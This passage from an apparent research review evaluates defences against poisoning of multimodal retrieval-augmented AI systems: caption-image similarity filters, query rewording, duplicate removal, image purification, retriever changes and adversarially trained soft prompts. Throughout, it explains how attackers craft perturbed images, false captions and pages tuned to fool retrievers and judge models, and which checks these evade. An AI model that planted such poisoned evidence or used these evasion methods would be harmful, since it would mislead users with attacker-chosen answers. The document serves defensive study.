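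A combined score can also hide an unusual image. Ju and colleagues cannot choose the captions of their poisoned images, and an accurate caption of an unrelated photo lowers the entry's score. To compensate, they tried to raise the similarity of the image alone to 0.3 above the best clean entry's total. An operator who checked the image and caption scores separately might notice such a gap, but Ju and colleagues did not test this. A cut-off on high image similarity would also remove some of the best genuine evidence. For example, if a shopper uploads the shop's own photo of a chair, the genuine product page has an image similarity of 1.

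Ha and colleagues also dismiss outlier detection, but they rely on a plot of the embeddings and did not test it. For the attack on all questions, the plot arguably suggests that outlier detection could work. The attack's images lie near the text embeddings and away from other images, so a filter that looked for outliers among images alone should have a good chance of finding them.

### Whether the caption matches the image

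The best-known way to check an entry's image against its caption is to embed both with a model such as CLIP and compute their cosine similarity. The filter drops the entry if the similarity is too low. Builders of large image-text datasets use this method to remove mismatched pairs.

Ha and colleagues set their threshold on more than 50,000 clean pairs, and the check still flagged no poisoned entry. If the false pairs had resembled clean ones, the check would have flagged about six out of 125 by chance, so the false images must have matched their captions better than clean images usually do. The attacker made each image from its caption, while genuine captions often mention names, dates and places that a photo does not show.

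In the entries aimed at all questions, each image started as random noise and the caption only asserts that the image is relevant, so a person would see no connection between them. The researchers explain that the perturbation moved the image's embedding towards the region where CLIP places text, which also made it similar to its caption. A filter with an upper limit on image-caption similarity might catch these entries, but the researchers tested only a lower limit.

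Edemacu and Shokri designed their attack to pass the check. They write the attacker's task as

maximise sim(query, caption), subject to sim(image, caption) ≥ τ

where τ is the lowest image-caption similarity the attacker will accept. The attacker cannot solve this directly, because most points in the embedding space do not correspond to a readable sentence, and so has to choose from a set of drafted captions. This example uses a photo of a white chair, with τ set to 0.20.

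| Candidate caption (invented figures) | sim(image, caption) | sim(query, caption) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What colours do Branch chairs come in? White only." | 0.17 | 0.86 | Discarded |
| "Branch office chair, available only in white" | 0.27 | 0.80 | Chosen |
| "White office chair beside a wooden desk" | 0.31 | 0.55 | Acceptable, but further from the question |

If τ is at least as high as the operator's threshold, and the attacker's model and the operator's give similar scores, the chosen caption passes the filter. The attacker can easily meet the τ requirement because the question and the photo are about the same thing. A caption about a Branch chair is similar to both, whatever colours it names.

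This explains why the scores of clean and poisoned captions overlapped on MultimodalQA. Edemacu and Shokri found the same overlap on WebQA with all four retrievers. When two sets of scores coincide, any threshold flags the same share of each, so a stricter threshold only removes more of both. They compared the distributions by eye and did not report detection rates. They give 0.2 as a detection threshold and show that the average clean caption scores well above it, but an average does not show how many clean captions fall below.

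The chest X-ray result looks better for the defence, probably because the attacker had not prepared for it. Yang and colleagues moved each scan towards a cluster centre without requiring it to stay close to its report. An adaptive attack could add that requirement, so the fall from 75.9% to 57.9% is likely near the best this check can do. The check might also catch the *Poisoned-MRAG* variant that copies the query's photo, but probably not the variant built to pass moderation.

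### True captions on irrelevant images

An entry with an accurate caption can pass these checks and still do harm, as Ju and colleagues showed with perturbed photos unrelated to the question. Captioning each image again and comparing the results often fails to expose the perturbation. A captioning model separate from the retriever gave the perturbed image exactly the same caption as the original in 67.5% of cases, and in 89.8% when the attacker also tried to preserve the caption.

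Ju and colleagues recommend checking whether each piece of evidence is relevant to the query, but they did not test any filter. Apart from the image processing described above, the only defence they tried was searching with four wordings of the question and merging the results, which reduced average attack success from 77.6% to 60.1%.

A vision-language model that reranks the retrieved entries already performs such a check, and Ha and colleagues measured its effect on their own attack. When the attacker knew the retriever, the share of questions for which the poisoned entry reached the generator fell from 88.8% to 60.8% if LLaVA picked one of five candidates from the images alone, and to 74.4% if it also saw the captions. When the attacker did not know the retriever, reranking raised the share from 36.0% to 43.2% with images alone and to 55.2% with captions as well.

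These entries are false but relevant, so a relevance check tends to score them highly. The check should work better against the irrelevant photos used by Ju and colleagues, as long as at least one genuine entry reaches the shortlist. When Ha and colleagues added five poisoned entries aimed at all questions, the right evidence reached the generator for only 1.6% of questions, with or without reranking.

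### Several checks in one defence

Luo, Feng, Gu and Xia presented IRAG, a defence for multimodal systems, at the ACM Web Conference in 2026. Liu, Lai and colleagues write that it combines image discrimination, explicit image-text matching and a step called hazard separation, which works over several references for each query. They do not explain how hazard separation works or report how well IRAG performs.

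Liu, Lai and colleagues raise three objections to IRAG. It needs several redundant references for each query, its checks add computation to every query, and defences of this kind are often tuned to particular attacks and may not transfer to new ones. The first objection matters for questions that have only one genuine source. Each MultimodalQA question used in poisoning tests, for example, has a single correct image-caption pair, so there may be no second genuine reference to compare it with. The objections are plausible, but Liu, Lai and colleagues did not measure how much computation IRAG adds or how well it works against new attacks. They were arguing for a competing defence, which adjusts the retriever, and their experiments compared it with RoCLIP, another training-based method, rather than with IRAG.

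### What a 5% false positive rate costs

Even a filter that detects most poisoned entries can be impractical, because poisoned entries are rare. In the InfoSeek knowledge base of 481,782 entries, a filter with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 24,000 clean ones. If it also caught all five entries that the attack in *Poisoned-MRAG* adds for one question, only about one flagged entry in 4,800 would be poisoned. A person would need about 67 hours to check the flagged entries at ten seconds each.

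The filters tested so far would not catch all five poisoned entries. If the combined detector caught each one independently at its best detection rate, 10.4%, it would have a 42% chance of catching at least one. A filter that caught all five would need a false positive rate of about one in 96,000 for half the entries it flagged to be poisoned. No study described here tested a filter at a false positive rate close to that.

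If an operator deleted flagged entries without reviewing them, about 5% of questions that depend on a single entry would lose their evidence. For questions that need two entries, as some in WebQA do, the figure would be nearly 10%.

Filtering only the retrieved entries avoids the long list but affects many ordinary queries. If the system retrieves three clean entries and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is

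1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. With five entries it is 23%. Flagging an entry does not always spoil the answer, since another entry may contain the same information. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because entries from the same source often share a style that the filter finds odd. For three entries, the true figure could be anywhere from 5%, if the filter always flags them together, to 15%, if it never flags two at once. If ten out of 10,000 queries were targets of an attack, the filter would interfere with about 1,400 clean queries in order to protect at most ten.

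Human reviewers face the same problem. Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral students in medicine to find altered reports in a set of 200. They scored the students with F1, which combines the share of altered reports found with the share of flagged reports that were altered. A perfect score is 1. The average was 0.49 when 20 reports were altered and 0.09 when two were. The researchers take this as evidence that the changes are hard to see, but much of the drop comes from the smaller number of altered reports. A reviewer who found half the altered reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the others in both cases would score 0.51 in the first and 0.16 in the second.

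Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by filtering less material. If a shop trusts its own catalogue and checks only uploads from unknown sellers, a 5% false positive rate means 50 false alarms per 1,000 clean uploads, which a person could review. An operator could also require two filters to agree before flagging an entry. If their errors were independent, two filters with 5% false positive rates would together flag 0.25% of clean entries, or about 1,200 in the InfoSeek knowledge base. But they would also miss any poisoned entry that either filter missed, which would be nearly all of them at the detection rates reported so far.

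### Checking captions in finer detail

Since one false detail hardly changes a caption's similarity score, Edemacu and Shokri suggest that future defences compare parts of the caption with regions of the image. In one of their examples, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the false caption describes them as studs. Such a defence would separate that claim from the rest of the caption, locate her ears in the photo, and check the claim against that region alone. Neither they nor the other researchers whose filters appear in this section tested this approach.

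The closest evidence comes from a control experiment in which Ha and colleagues added a second copy of each genuine photo to the knowledge base, with a false caption. When LLaVA reranked the candidates by image alone, it could not distinguish the two entries, and it chose the false one for 38.4% of questions and the genuine one for 31.2%. When it also had the captions, it chose the false entry for 28.0% and the genuine one for 58.4%, even though it was prompted only to judge whether the image was relevant. Prompting it to judge directly whether the caption was accurate might work better.

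In the same experiment, the system gave the attacker's answer to fewer than 8% of questions, and accuracy did not fall. The generator apparently relied on the photo more than on the caption. Counting on this would be risky, because Edemacu and Shokri also used CLIP and LLaVA on MultimodalQA, and their false captions reduced accuracy from 60% to 41%. They had chosen captions that were close to the question, and their generator received the captions along with the images.

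Even a very accurate check of this kind would cover only some attacks. It could expose a false caption about something visible in a genuine photo, but not a false pair whose image the attacker generated to fit the caption, or an edited photo whose caption matches the edited image. Detecting those requires image forensics or outside evidence. Many false claims are also about things that no photo can settle. A photo of a white chair is consistent with the claim that the chair comes only in white, so the check would have to return "cannot tell". Genuine captions also contain many such claims, so an operator who rejected every entry with an unverifiable claim would lose much of the knowledge base.

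## Rewriting queries, cleaning images and changing how entries are retrieved

The defences in this section change something the attack depends on, such as the wording of the query, the stored images or the way the system searches. Unlike filters, they don't have to judge whether an entry is poisoned. If an attacker has tuned an entry to one exact question or one retriever, a small change may push it out of the top-k. Genuine entries match the query because their content is relevant, so most should stay in the top-k.

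Liu and colleagues ran the widest set of these tests, using both versions of their attack, one with copied photos and one with perturbed images. The system normally retrieved three entries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers.

### Rewording the question

In query paraphrasing, a language model rewords each question before the system searches. A poisoned entry that contains the exact question, or an image tuned to it, may match the new wording less well. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five versions of each question and left the query's photo unchanged. Ha and colleagues picked one of five rewordings at random, and Edemacu and Shokri repeated their whole experiment with reworded questions. The table shows attack success rates before and after rewording.

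| Attack | Dataset | Poison retrieval | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, perturbed image | InfoSeek | 97% → 79% | 94% → 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, perturbed image | OVEN | 95% → 95% | 88% → 87% |
| Liu and colleagues, copied photo | InfoSeek | 100% → 100% | 98% → 95% |
| Liu and colleagues, copied photo | OVEN | 100% → 100% | 96% → 95% |
| Ha and colleagues, retriever unknown | MultimodalQA | 36.0% → 40.0% | 22.4% → 24.8% |
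| Ha and colleagues, retriever known | MultimodalQA | 88.8% → 85.6% | 56.8% → 51.2% |
| Edemacu and Shokri, CLIP and LLaVA | MultimodalQA | 40.4% → 40.9% | 40.1% → 37.6% |
| Edemacu and Shokri, SigLIP and BLIP-2 | MultimodalQA | 86.5% → 86.1% | 91.6% → 87.1% |

Rewording the text of a query has little effect on the retrieval of a poisoned entry that copies the query's photo, because the photo stays the same. Suppose a system averages image similarity and text similarity, and a poisoned entry scores 1.00 for its photo and 0.90 for its text (invented figures). If rewording lowers the text score to 0.75, the average falls only from 0.95 to about 0.88. A genuine entry that scores 0.80 and 0.50 averages 0.65, which is still well below the poisoned entry.

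The perturbed images on InfoSeek were the exception, probably because those entries relied more on the copied question. When Liu and colleagues left the question out of the poisoned text, retrieval success for perturbed images fell from 97% to 42% on InfoSeek, but only from 95% to 71% on OVEN.

Edemacu and Shokri's false captions were still retrieved after queries were reworded because embeddings represent meaning more than exact wording. The embedding of a caption about the colours of Branch chairs is close to those of both "What colours do Branch chairs come in?" and "Which colours is the Branch chair sold in?" Across their four retrievers and two datasets, rewording changed the retrieval of poisoned captions by at most 1.3 percentage points. The attacker's answer became up to 4.5 points less common, so most of that change must have come from the generator, which also received the reworded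 query. Correct answers also became less common in seven of the eight set-ups on MultimodalQA, which suggests that rewording made the generator slightly less accurate in general.

Ha and colleagues used a retriever that compared the question only with images. Their perturbed images still matched after rewording, because a reworded question has an embedding close to the original's. The drop from 56.8% to 51.2% is seven questions out of 125. They expected rewording to weaken the single entry they used to attack all questions, because they had tuned it to a reranking prompt that included each original question, but accuracy under that attack stayed at 9.6%.

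Ju and colleagues found that 84.4% of their successful attacks on single questions still worked after rewording. Their other test, which searched with four wordings and merged the results, used a method called reciprocal rank fusion. Each search lists its ten best entries, and an entry's merged score is

score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank), over the lists that include the entry

An entry that ranks tenth in all four lists scores 4/70, or 0.057. One that ranks first in three lists and is missing from the fourth scores 3/61, or 0.049. Merging therefore penalises an entry that matches only some of the wordings. However, all four searches used the same query photo, so the photo's contribution to the match was the same in each.

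Rewording the query had a larger effect on Shereen and colleagues' attack on document screenshots, at least with one retriever. ColPali ranked the poisoned page first in two or three of five runs before rewording, depending on which generator the attacker had tuned the page for, and in one run afterwards. CLIP still ranked the page first in every run, and GME did so in four of five.

Shereen and colleagues write that rewording questions left the generators' answers unchanged, but their detailed results show that the answers were less similar to the attacker's text in all nine combinations of retriever and generator. Part of the drop may come from a different target text, because failed attacks scored about 0.46 in the main experiment and about −0.1 in the defence tests. A fairer comparison is with another defence test, where failures also scored about −0.1. In that test, SmolVLM scored 1.00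 on pages made for CLIP and GME and 0.77 on pages made for ColPali. With reworded questions, the scores were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.21 respectively. Rewording can evidently weaken the effect of pixel changes that make a generator write a set text, even when the page is still retrieved.

Only these experiments measure how much rewording queries reduces retrieval accuracy on clean data. The share of questions for which the right page ranked first fell from 21% to 17% with CLIP, from 67% to 61% with ColPali, and from 58% to 51% with GME. The share with the right page in the top five fell by about three points for each retriever. Rewording also requires an extra call to a language model for every query.

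None of these researchers tested an attacker who prepares for rewording by tuning an entry to several versions of a question. In the closest experiment, Shereen and colleagues tuned a page to five related questions. CLIP ranked it first for 80% to 88% of them, but ColPali and GME did so for only 12% to 24%. Rewordings of a single question are more alike than five related questions, so an attacker who tuned an entry to rewordings would probably do better.

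### Removing duplicate images

Liu and colleagues' copied-photo attack puts the same image into the knowledge base five times. An operator can find such copies with a hash function, which turns identical files into the same short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string. Liu and colleagues computed a standard SHA-256 hash for every image and removed entries with repeated images.

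For the copied photos, this reduced how often the system gave the attacker's answer, from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 78% on OVEN. Accuracy recovered from 2% to 42% on InfoSeek and from 2% to 12% on OVEN. It had no effect on the perturbed images, because the attacker had generated a different picture for each entry.

Retrieval success for the copied photos fell from 100% to 33% on both datasets. This equals one of the three retrieved entries, so one copy apparently still reached the generator for every question. The defence helped by freeing the other two places for genuine evidence, but it would not hinder an attacker who needs only one entry.

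Exact hashing is also easy to evade. Changing one pixel in each of the five copies would give them different hashes but leave their embeddings almost the same.

Liu and colleagues do not report how removing duplicates affects clean accuracy. Removing them could delete useful entries, since a shop may use one photo for two products with different descriptions. If an attacker adds a genuine photo again with a false caption, the false entry is removed only if the defence keeps the older copy; if it keeps the newer one, it deletes the genuine entry instead.

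Near-duplicate hashing would be harder to evade. It computes the hash from coarse features, such as the pattern of light and dark in a shrunken copy, so images that differ by a few pixels should get similar hashes. It might also match a realistically edited photo to its original if both are in the knowledge base, though it would not show which is genuine. It would also group many harmless images, such as photos of the same chair in black and in white. An operator could preserve more evidence by limiting each group to one place in the top-k instead of deleting entries. None of the researchers discussed here tested near-duplicate hashing against these attacks.

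### Cleaning the images

Purification processes every stored image to remove small pixel changes an attacker may have made. Liu and colleagues used Zero-shot Image Purification, which first applies a simple transformation that destroys fine perturbations along with some genuine detail. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that builds pictures by gradually removing noise, then restores the content. The researchers processed all 335,135 images in the OVEN knowledge base as well as the poisoned ones, but did not run this test on InfoSeek.

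For perturbed images, purification reduced retrieval success from 95% to 30% and the share of questions that got the attacker's answer from 88% to 22%. In a separate experiment, the same attack without perturbation achieved 31% retrieval success and produced the attacker's answer for 22% of questions. Purification therefore seems to have removed almost all the benefit of the perturbation. The remaining success probably came from the false text, which still included the question.

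With copied photos, the attacker's answer still appeared 92% of the time, down from 96%. Retrieval success fell by 27 points, perhaps because the stored copy no longer matched the query's photo exactly.

Clean accuracy fell from 82% to 70%, a drop of six questions out of 50. The diffusion model may have changed details that the retriever or the generator needed. For an operator who expects few attacks, this loss is a stronger objection to the defence than the computation it requires.

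The processing took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, or roughly one GPU-second per image. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems. But an operator would process the existing images once and then each new image as it arrives, so the processing time may be acceptable for a knowledge base of this size. It would be a bigger problem for a collection of billions of images.

The test used fairly large perturbations, which could change each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255. With a limit of 8 levels and no defence, the attack still produced the attacker's answer for 64% of OVEN questions. The researchers did not test whether purification works as well on these smaller changes, or whether an attacker could design perturbations that still work after purification. Shereen and colleagues also leave the effect of JPEG compression on their poisoned pages to future work.

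Purification cannot correct an image that clearly shows something false. If it faithfully restores one of the photos that Liang and colleagues edited, it restores the false detail too. The same applies to a generated picture of a white chair. Purification does not change captions, so it cannot correct a false one.

### Searching by image or text alone

An entry designed to match a combined image-and-text query may match less well if the system searches with only one part. Liu and colleagues tried searching with the photo alone and with the question alone. They also ran both searches separately and gave the generator the top three results from each, six in all. The table shows their results on InfoSeek. Poison retrieval appears to be the share of retrieved results that were poisoned.

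| Search method | Clean accuracy | Perturbed image: poison retrieval | Perturbed image: attacker's answer | Copied photo: poison retrieval | Copied photo: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined query | 95% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo only | 35% | 55% | 60% | 93% | 85% |
| Question only | 15% | 57% | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Both, merged | 60% | 56% | 65% | 62% | 85% |

Searching by question alone gave the best protection against copied photos, but it made the system nearly useless. A typical InfoSeek question, "Who is the developer of this aircraft?", does not identify the aircraft. On OVEN, this method reduced the success rates of both attacks to about 20% and clean accuracy to almost zero.

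Merging preserved more accuracy but offered little protection against copied photos. Nearly all of the three entries found by photo were poisoned, as was about one of those found by question, so on average nearly four of the six entries the generator received were poisoned.

These tests used only 20 questions per dataset, so one question changes a result by five percentage points. Merged retrieval's clean accuracy of 60% represents 12 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The large losses in clean accuracy are still clear, but there are too few questions to establish smaller differences between the methods.

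Searching by one modality may be more practical where the query is text alone. Ha and colleagues compared the question only with stored images, and their system worked reasonably well without poisoned entries. When they attached false captions to blank or irrelevant pictures, the system never retrieved those entries. But when they attached the captions to copies of the genuine photos, and used no reranking, poisoned entries reached the generator for 43.2% of questions. Ignoring captions during the search therefore stops only attackers who cannot copy a suitable photo.

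### Changing or combining retrievers

ColPali, which resisted pages aimed at all questions, compares queries and pages in more detail than CLIP does. It computes a separate embedding for each part of the question and each part of the page, then scores the page by

score = sum, over the parts of the question, of the highest similarity to any part of the page

Under ColPali's scoring rule, a page needs a good match for each part of the question to score well. Shereen and colleagues tested how much this rule contributes to ColPali's resistance to poisoning. When they used the average similarity instead of the highest, a malicious page aimed at all questions ranked first for 25% of them, up from none. When they instead averaged the question's embeddings into one and the page's embeddings into another, such a page ranked first for only 5%, so the scoring rule cannot fully explain the resistance.

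Changing the retriever gives much less protection against a page aimed at one question. CLIP, ColPali and GME all ranked such a page first in every run on a second collection, which contained 1,538 pages of company reports.

Edemacu and Shokri propose using several retrievers and filtering out entries on which they disagree. They did not test this, but results from Shereen and colleagues give some indication of how it would work. When they tuned pages to CLIP, ColPali and GME together, CLIP ranked the pages first in all five runs, ColPali in two and GME in none. Even an attacker who knew all three retrievers would therefore have had trouble making them agree.

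Poisoned entries that match a query through their meaning would be harder to catch. When Ha and colleagues tested images perturbed for CLIP on OpenCLIP, a related retriever, poisoned entries still reached the generator for 52.8% of questions. The figure was 44.8% without any perturbation, so most of the match came from what the images showed. The false captions of Edemacu and Shokri also worked well with several retrievers, so those retrievers would tend to agree on them.

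Requiring retrievers to agree on the first result would lose the right image more often with some combinations than with others. On clean MultimodalQA data, CLIP ranked the right image first for 96.5% of questions and OpenCLIP for 97.8%, so both did so for at least 94.3%. SigLIP ranked it first for only 15.2%, so requiring SigLIP and CLIP to agree would lose the right image for at least 84.8% of questions.

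### More pages and a second model

Shereen and colleagues tested two further defences on document screenshots. One retrieves five pages instead of one, so that genuine pages can outweigh the poisoned page. With CLIP and SmolVLM, the answers' similarity to the attacker's text fell from 1.00 to −0.05 for poisoned pages aimed at one question, and from 0.93 to −0.02 for those aimed at all questions.

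An attacker who prepared for five retrieved pages, practising on a tenth of the knowledge base, raised these scores to 0.57 and 0.54. With ColPali and GME, the adapted pages scored no higher than 0.02. Shereen and colleagues conclude that retrieving more pages does not guarantee robustness, which is correct for CLIP. The GME results are more encouraging, but the ColPali results are harder to interpret because the adapted page for one question also failed when the system retrieved a single page.

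They do not report clean answer accuracy with five pages, but GME retrieved the right page for 94% of questions when it returned five pages, compared with 58% when it returned only one. However, the generator has to process five times as many images.

The other defence asks a vision-language model to judge whether the retrieved page is relevant to the question, whether the answer is relevant, and whether the answer agrees with the page. Scores run from 0 for rejection to 1 for approval. For pages aimed at one question, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5 gave average scores of at most 0.03 on all three checks. SmolVLM was a much weaker judge, scoring page relevance at 0.63.

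When the attacker also tuned the page to deceive the judge, the scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.87 for InternVL3 and to 1.00 for Qwen2.5. The researchers conclude that a judge does not make the system more robust. Yet tuning the page to deceive other judges barely raised the scores for these two, so a capable judge unknown to the attacker might still work well. The experiment does not show how often the judges would reject genuine answers, which an operator would need to know before using one.

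### Which attacks each measure can affect

The table covers defences that change how queries match entries in the knowledge base. Where a defence has not been tested against an attack, the results shown are inferred from how the two work.

| Measure | Can weaken | Has little or no effect on | Cost on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Text or pixels tuned to one wording | Copied photos, captions close in meaning, queries that are only an image | Right page first 4 to 7 points less often |
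| Exact duplicate removal | Several entries with the same image file | Single entries, altered copies | Not reported |
| Near-duplicate hashing | Slightly altered copies, edited photos stored beside the original | Newly generated pictures | Not tested |
| Purification | Perturbed images | False captions, copied photos, generated pictures, realistic edits | Accuracy 82% → 70% |
| Photo-only or question-only search | Entries that rely on the unused part of the query | Entries that match the remaining part | Accuracy 95% → 35% or 15% |
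| Merged search | Entries that match only one part of the query, to a limited extent | Several entries with copied photos | Accuracy 95% → 60% |
| Disagreement between retrievers | Images perturbed for one retriever | Captions close in meaning, copied photos, realistic edits | Not tested |

An operator could combine measures to cover more attacks, but none of these researchers tested a combination. Purification and duplicate removal together would act on both versions of Liu and colleagues' attack, but would still leave one copied photo in place. On OVEN, a single copy produced the attacker's answer for 78% of questions.

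## Training the retriever to rank poisoned entries lower

An operator can also retrain the retriever so that poisoned entries no longer rank near the top. A perturbed photo of something unrelated scores high for a question about Branch chairs only because the encoder is too sensitive to small pixel changes. Training that reduces this sensitivity should remove the false similarity but barely change the score of a genuine page about the chair, which matches the question because of what it shows and describes.

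The main defence of this kind is DSPrompt, by Liu, Lai and colleagues. It cut the success rate of one attack from 81.15% to 6.66%, but they did not test it against an attacker who had access to the retrained encoder.

### Evidence for the premise, and an objection

A control experiment by Ju and colleagues supports the premise. They added their unrelated photos to the InfoSeek knowledge base, first unaltered and then with random noise in place of the computed pixel changes. None of the photos reached the top three for any of 1,000 queries in either case. The high ranks in the actual attack therefore came from the computed changes.

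These changes also work on queries they were not designed for. Ju and colleagues moved images perturbed for InfoSeek queries into a WebQA knowledge base and represented each entry by its image alone. At least one of the images reached the top three for 85% to 98% of WebQA questions, depending on the retriever. If the weakness is that general, training a retriever on one set of queries might also protect it on others.

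*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), which studies perturbed entries that match many queries at once, gives two reasons to doubt this kind of training. Researchers have mostly demonstrated it on small datasets of tiny images, whereas retrieval uses detailed photos and much larger models. A retriever also has to respond to small differences to distinguish similar genuine entries. For example, photos of a black chair and a dark grey one may differ only slightly in their pixels, but a shopper may want only one of them.

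Developers already train text retrievers on difficult examples. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes training them on passages that look relevant but are misleading, and on text with typing errors. It lists no equivalent methods for images. DSPrompt extends training on misleading examples to image-text pairs, using a simulated attacker to supply the examples.

### How DSPrompt changes the encoder

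DSPrompt starts from an existing CLIP-style retriever and keeps all its original parameters fixed. The retriever's encoder splits an image into patches and a text into word pieces, and represents each patch or word piece as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then pass through a series of layers, in which they influence one another.

DSPrompt adds a few extra tokens, called soft prompts, to every layer of both the image encoder and the text encoder. Training sets their numbers, which do not correspond to any words. Each layer works as follows:

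1. The system inserts that layer's soft prompts after the first token.
2. The layer processes all the tokens together, so the soft prompts alter the others.
3. The system removes the soft prompts and passes the remaining tokens to the next layer, which has soft prompts of its own.

In an encoder with L layers, the number of soft prompts in layer ℓ is

2^(⌈3ℓ/L⌉ − 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives one per layer in the first third of the encoder, two in the middle third and four in the last. A 12-layer encoder would have 28 in total. Liu, Lai and colleagues put more of them in the later layers because they expect most of the matching between images and text to happen there. The soft prompts add less than 1% to the retriever's parameters.

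### Training against a simulated attacker

The training data are 5,000 queries from OVEN. For each query, a simulated attacker makes two poisoned entries designed to beat the current encoder. It fills in a set of caption templates and keeps the caption most similar to the query. Some templates combine a caption from another entry with a stock reply such as "Sorry, I don't know". Others combine the query with a false answer and a supporting description, both written by a language model. In one example, the language model describes a plastic trashcan as metal.

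The attacker then alters a photo in 20 small steps, each changing the pixels in the direction that raises the entry's similarity to the query. No colour value may change by more than about 13 levels out of 255.

Next, the training procedure adjusts the soft prompts to lower the new entries' ranks. The attacker then starts again against the adjusted encoder, so the defence never trains on one fixed set of poisoned entries. Researchers call this a min-max objective, because one side maximises a quantity while the other minimises a loss:

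- Attacker: choose the pixel changes and caption that maximise sim(query, poisoned entry).
- Defender: choose the soft prompts that minimise the average loss over all queries, given those poisoned entries.

The loss has three parts:

loss = ranking loss + 0.5 × reverse loss + anchor loss

The ranking loss is contrastive, meaning that it compares the genuine entry with competing ones. If s is an entry's similarity to the query,

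ranking loss = −log [ exp(s_genuine / 0.07) / sum of exp(s / 0.07) over the genuine entry and its competitors ]

The competitors are the simulated poisoned entries and the genuine entries for other queries in the same training batch. In one of the researchers' examples, genuine entries have a similarity of about 0.80 and a poisoned entry has 0.97. With only one genuine entry and one poisoned entry, the fraction in square brackets would be 0.08 and the loss 2.5. If training lowered the poisoned entry's similarity to 0.60, the fraction would rise to 0.95 and the loss would fall to 0.06.

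The reverse loss compares a genuine entry's distance to its own query with its distances to other queries. The loss is lower when the entry is closer to its own query, which discourages the encoder from placing entries close to every query.

The anchor loss is the squared distance that training moves the embeddings of each query and its genuine entry from their original positions. Without it, training could lower the rank of poisoned entries by rearranging the whole embedding space, which would disrupt ordinary searches. Poisoned entries have no anchor, so their embeddings can move freely.

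The "genuine" entry in training is the clean entry that the original retriever ranked first, whether or not it contains the right answer. Training therefore preserves the original retriever's mistakes as well as its correct rankings.

After training, the operator computes new embeddings for the whole knowledge base once and then searches it in the usual way.

### What the tests found

Liu, Lai and colleagues tested three attacks. They ran the version of Zhang and colleagues' attack that targets a whole class of images on two image collections, Places365 and ImageNet. They also tested Ha and colleagues' attack on all questions and Liu and colleagues' perturbed-image attack.

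Two columns in the table measure how much the defence degrades normal use. Retrieval utility compares the defended retriever's top three entries with the original top three, using the original encoder's similarity scores. Answer fidelity is the share of answers that match those the same generator gave without any poisoning.

| Attack and dataset | Defence | Poison ranked first | Poison in top 3 | Attacker's answer given | Retrieval utility | Answer fidelity |
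|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class, Places365 | None | 82.30% | 88.05% | 81.15% | – | 17.70% |
| | RoCLIP | 25.75% | 29.32% | 26.03% | 80.26% | 70.96% |
| | DSPrompt | 6.71% | 6.96% | 6.66% | 98.84% | 93.18% |
| Whole class, ImageNet | None | 71.40% | 88.84% | 62.67% | – | 39.84% |
| | RoCLIP | 57.56% | 66.96% | 32.30% | 73.23% | 60.10% |
| | DSPrompt | 4.40% | 5.40% | 4.40% | 99.23% | 95.40% |
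| All questions, WebQA | None | 73.00% | 94.00% | 87.00% | – | 14.74% |
| | RoCLIP | 67.00% | 83.00% | 38.00% | 74.70% | 17.00% |
| | DSPrompt | 0.28% | 0.56% | 0.64% | 69.54% | 80.21% |
| Perturbed image, InfoSeek | None | 100.00% | 100.00% | 60.00% | – | 30.00% |
| | RoCLIP | 83.00% | 100.00% | 58.00% | 74.70% | 56.00% |
| | DSPrompt | 18.00% | 18.00% | 12.00% | 92.88% | 70.00% |

DSPrompt made every attack much less effective. On Places365, the average similarity of poisoned entries to the query fell from 0.68 to 0.53, while that of clean entries fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Attacks were also much less effective in tests with SigLIP as the retriever and Qwen-VL as the generator.

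In the researchers' results for DSPrompt, poison still ranked first for 18% of InfoSeek queries, although they write that the défense reduced this share to single digits on all four datasets. The InfoSeek test had only 50 questions, so 18% represents nine of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 94% in the original work, although the poisoned entry ranked first every time. The difference in success rate probably comes from the generator and the way it received the evidence.

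Some of the comparisons are less reliable than they look. On WebQA, the poison retrieval and attack success rates are all whole percentages without a defence and with RoCLIP, which suggests a test of 100 questions, but DSPrompt's rates of 0.28%, 0.56% and 0.64% would need a much larger test. On InfoSeek, RoCLIP's 83% cannot come from 50 questions. That figure and RoCLIP's retrieval utility of 74.70% also appear in its WebQA results, so they may be copying errors.

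On Places365, DSPrompt was as effective against ten poisoned entries as against one. But even without a defence, the extra entries raised the attack's success rate only from 81.15% to 82.77%. The entries may have been so alike that they succeeded or failed together, in which case the test is weak evidence of how well DSPrompt would work against a more varied set.

Putting more soft prompts in later layers than in earlier ones seems to matter little. In a smaller experiment with shorter training, the attack success rate was 15% with this arrangement and 16% with equal numbers in every layer or more in the early layers. Using soft prompts only in the last third of the layers lowered attack success to 12%, compared with 15% when they were used throughout, but also lowered retrieval utility by two points.

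### What it costs on clean data

DSPrompt seems to do very little harm to answers on Places365 and ImageNet. About 7% of answers on Places365 differed from the clean ones, but a poisoned entry reached the top three for about the same share of queries, so the poisoned entries that remained could explain nearly all the changed answers.

The drawback is greater on WebQA, where about 20% of answers changed although poison reached the top three for only 0.56% of questions. Most of these changes probably came from different clean evidence, since retrieval utility fell to about 70%. One possible reason is that WebQA questions contain only text, while the OVEN queries used for training include a photo. On InfoSeek, 15 of the 50 answers changed, but poison reached the top three for only nine questions, so at least six answers changed without poison in the top three.

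Retrieval utility can also stay high when the defended retriever loses important entries. For example, if the original top three entries each had a similarity of 0.70 to the query and the defended retriever replaced them with entries at 0.65 (invented figures), retrieval utility would be 93%, even if one of the replaced entries was the only one containing the answer. Liu, Lai and colleagues do not report clean accuracy or how often the defended retriever finds the right entry. Answer fidelity cannot replace these measures, because a changed answer is not always worse.

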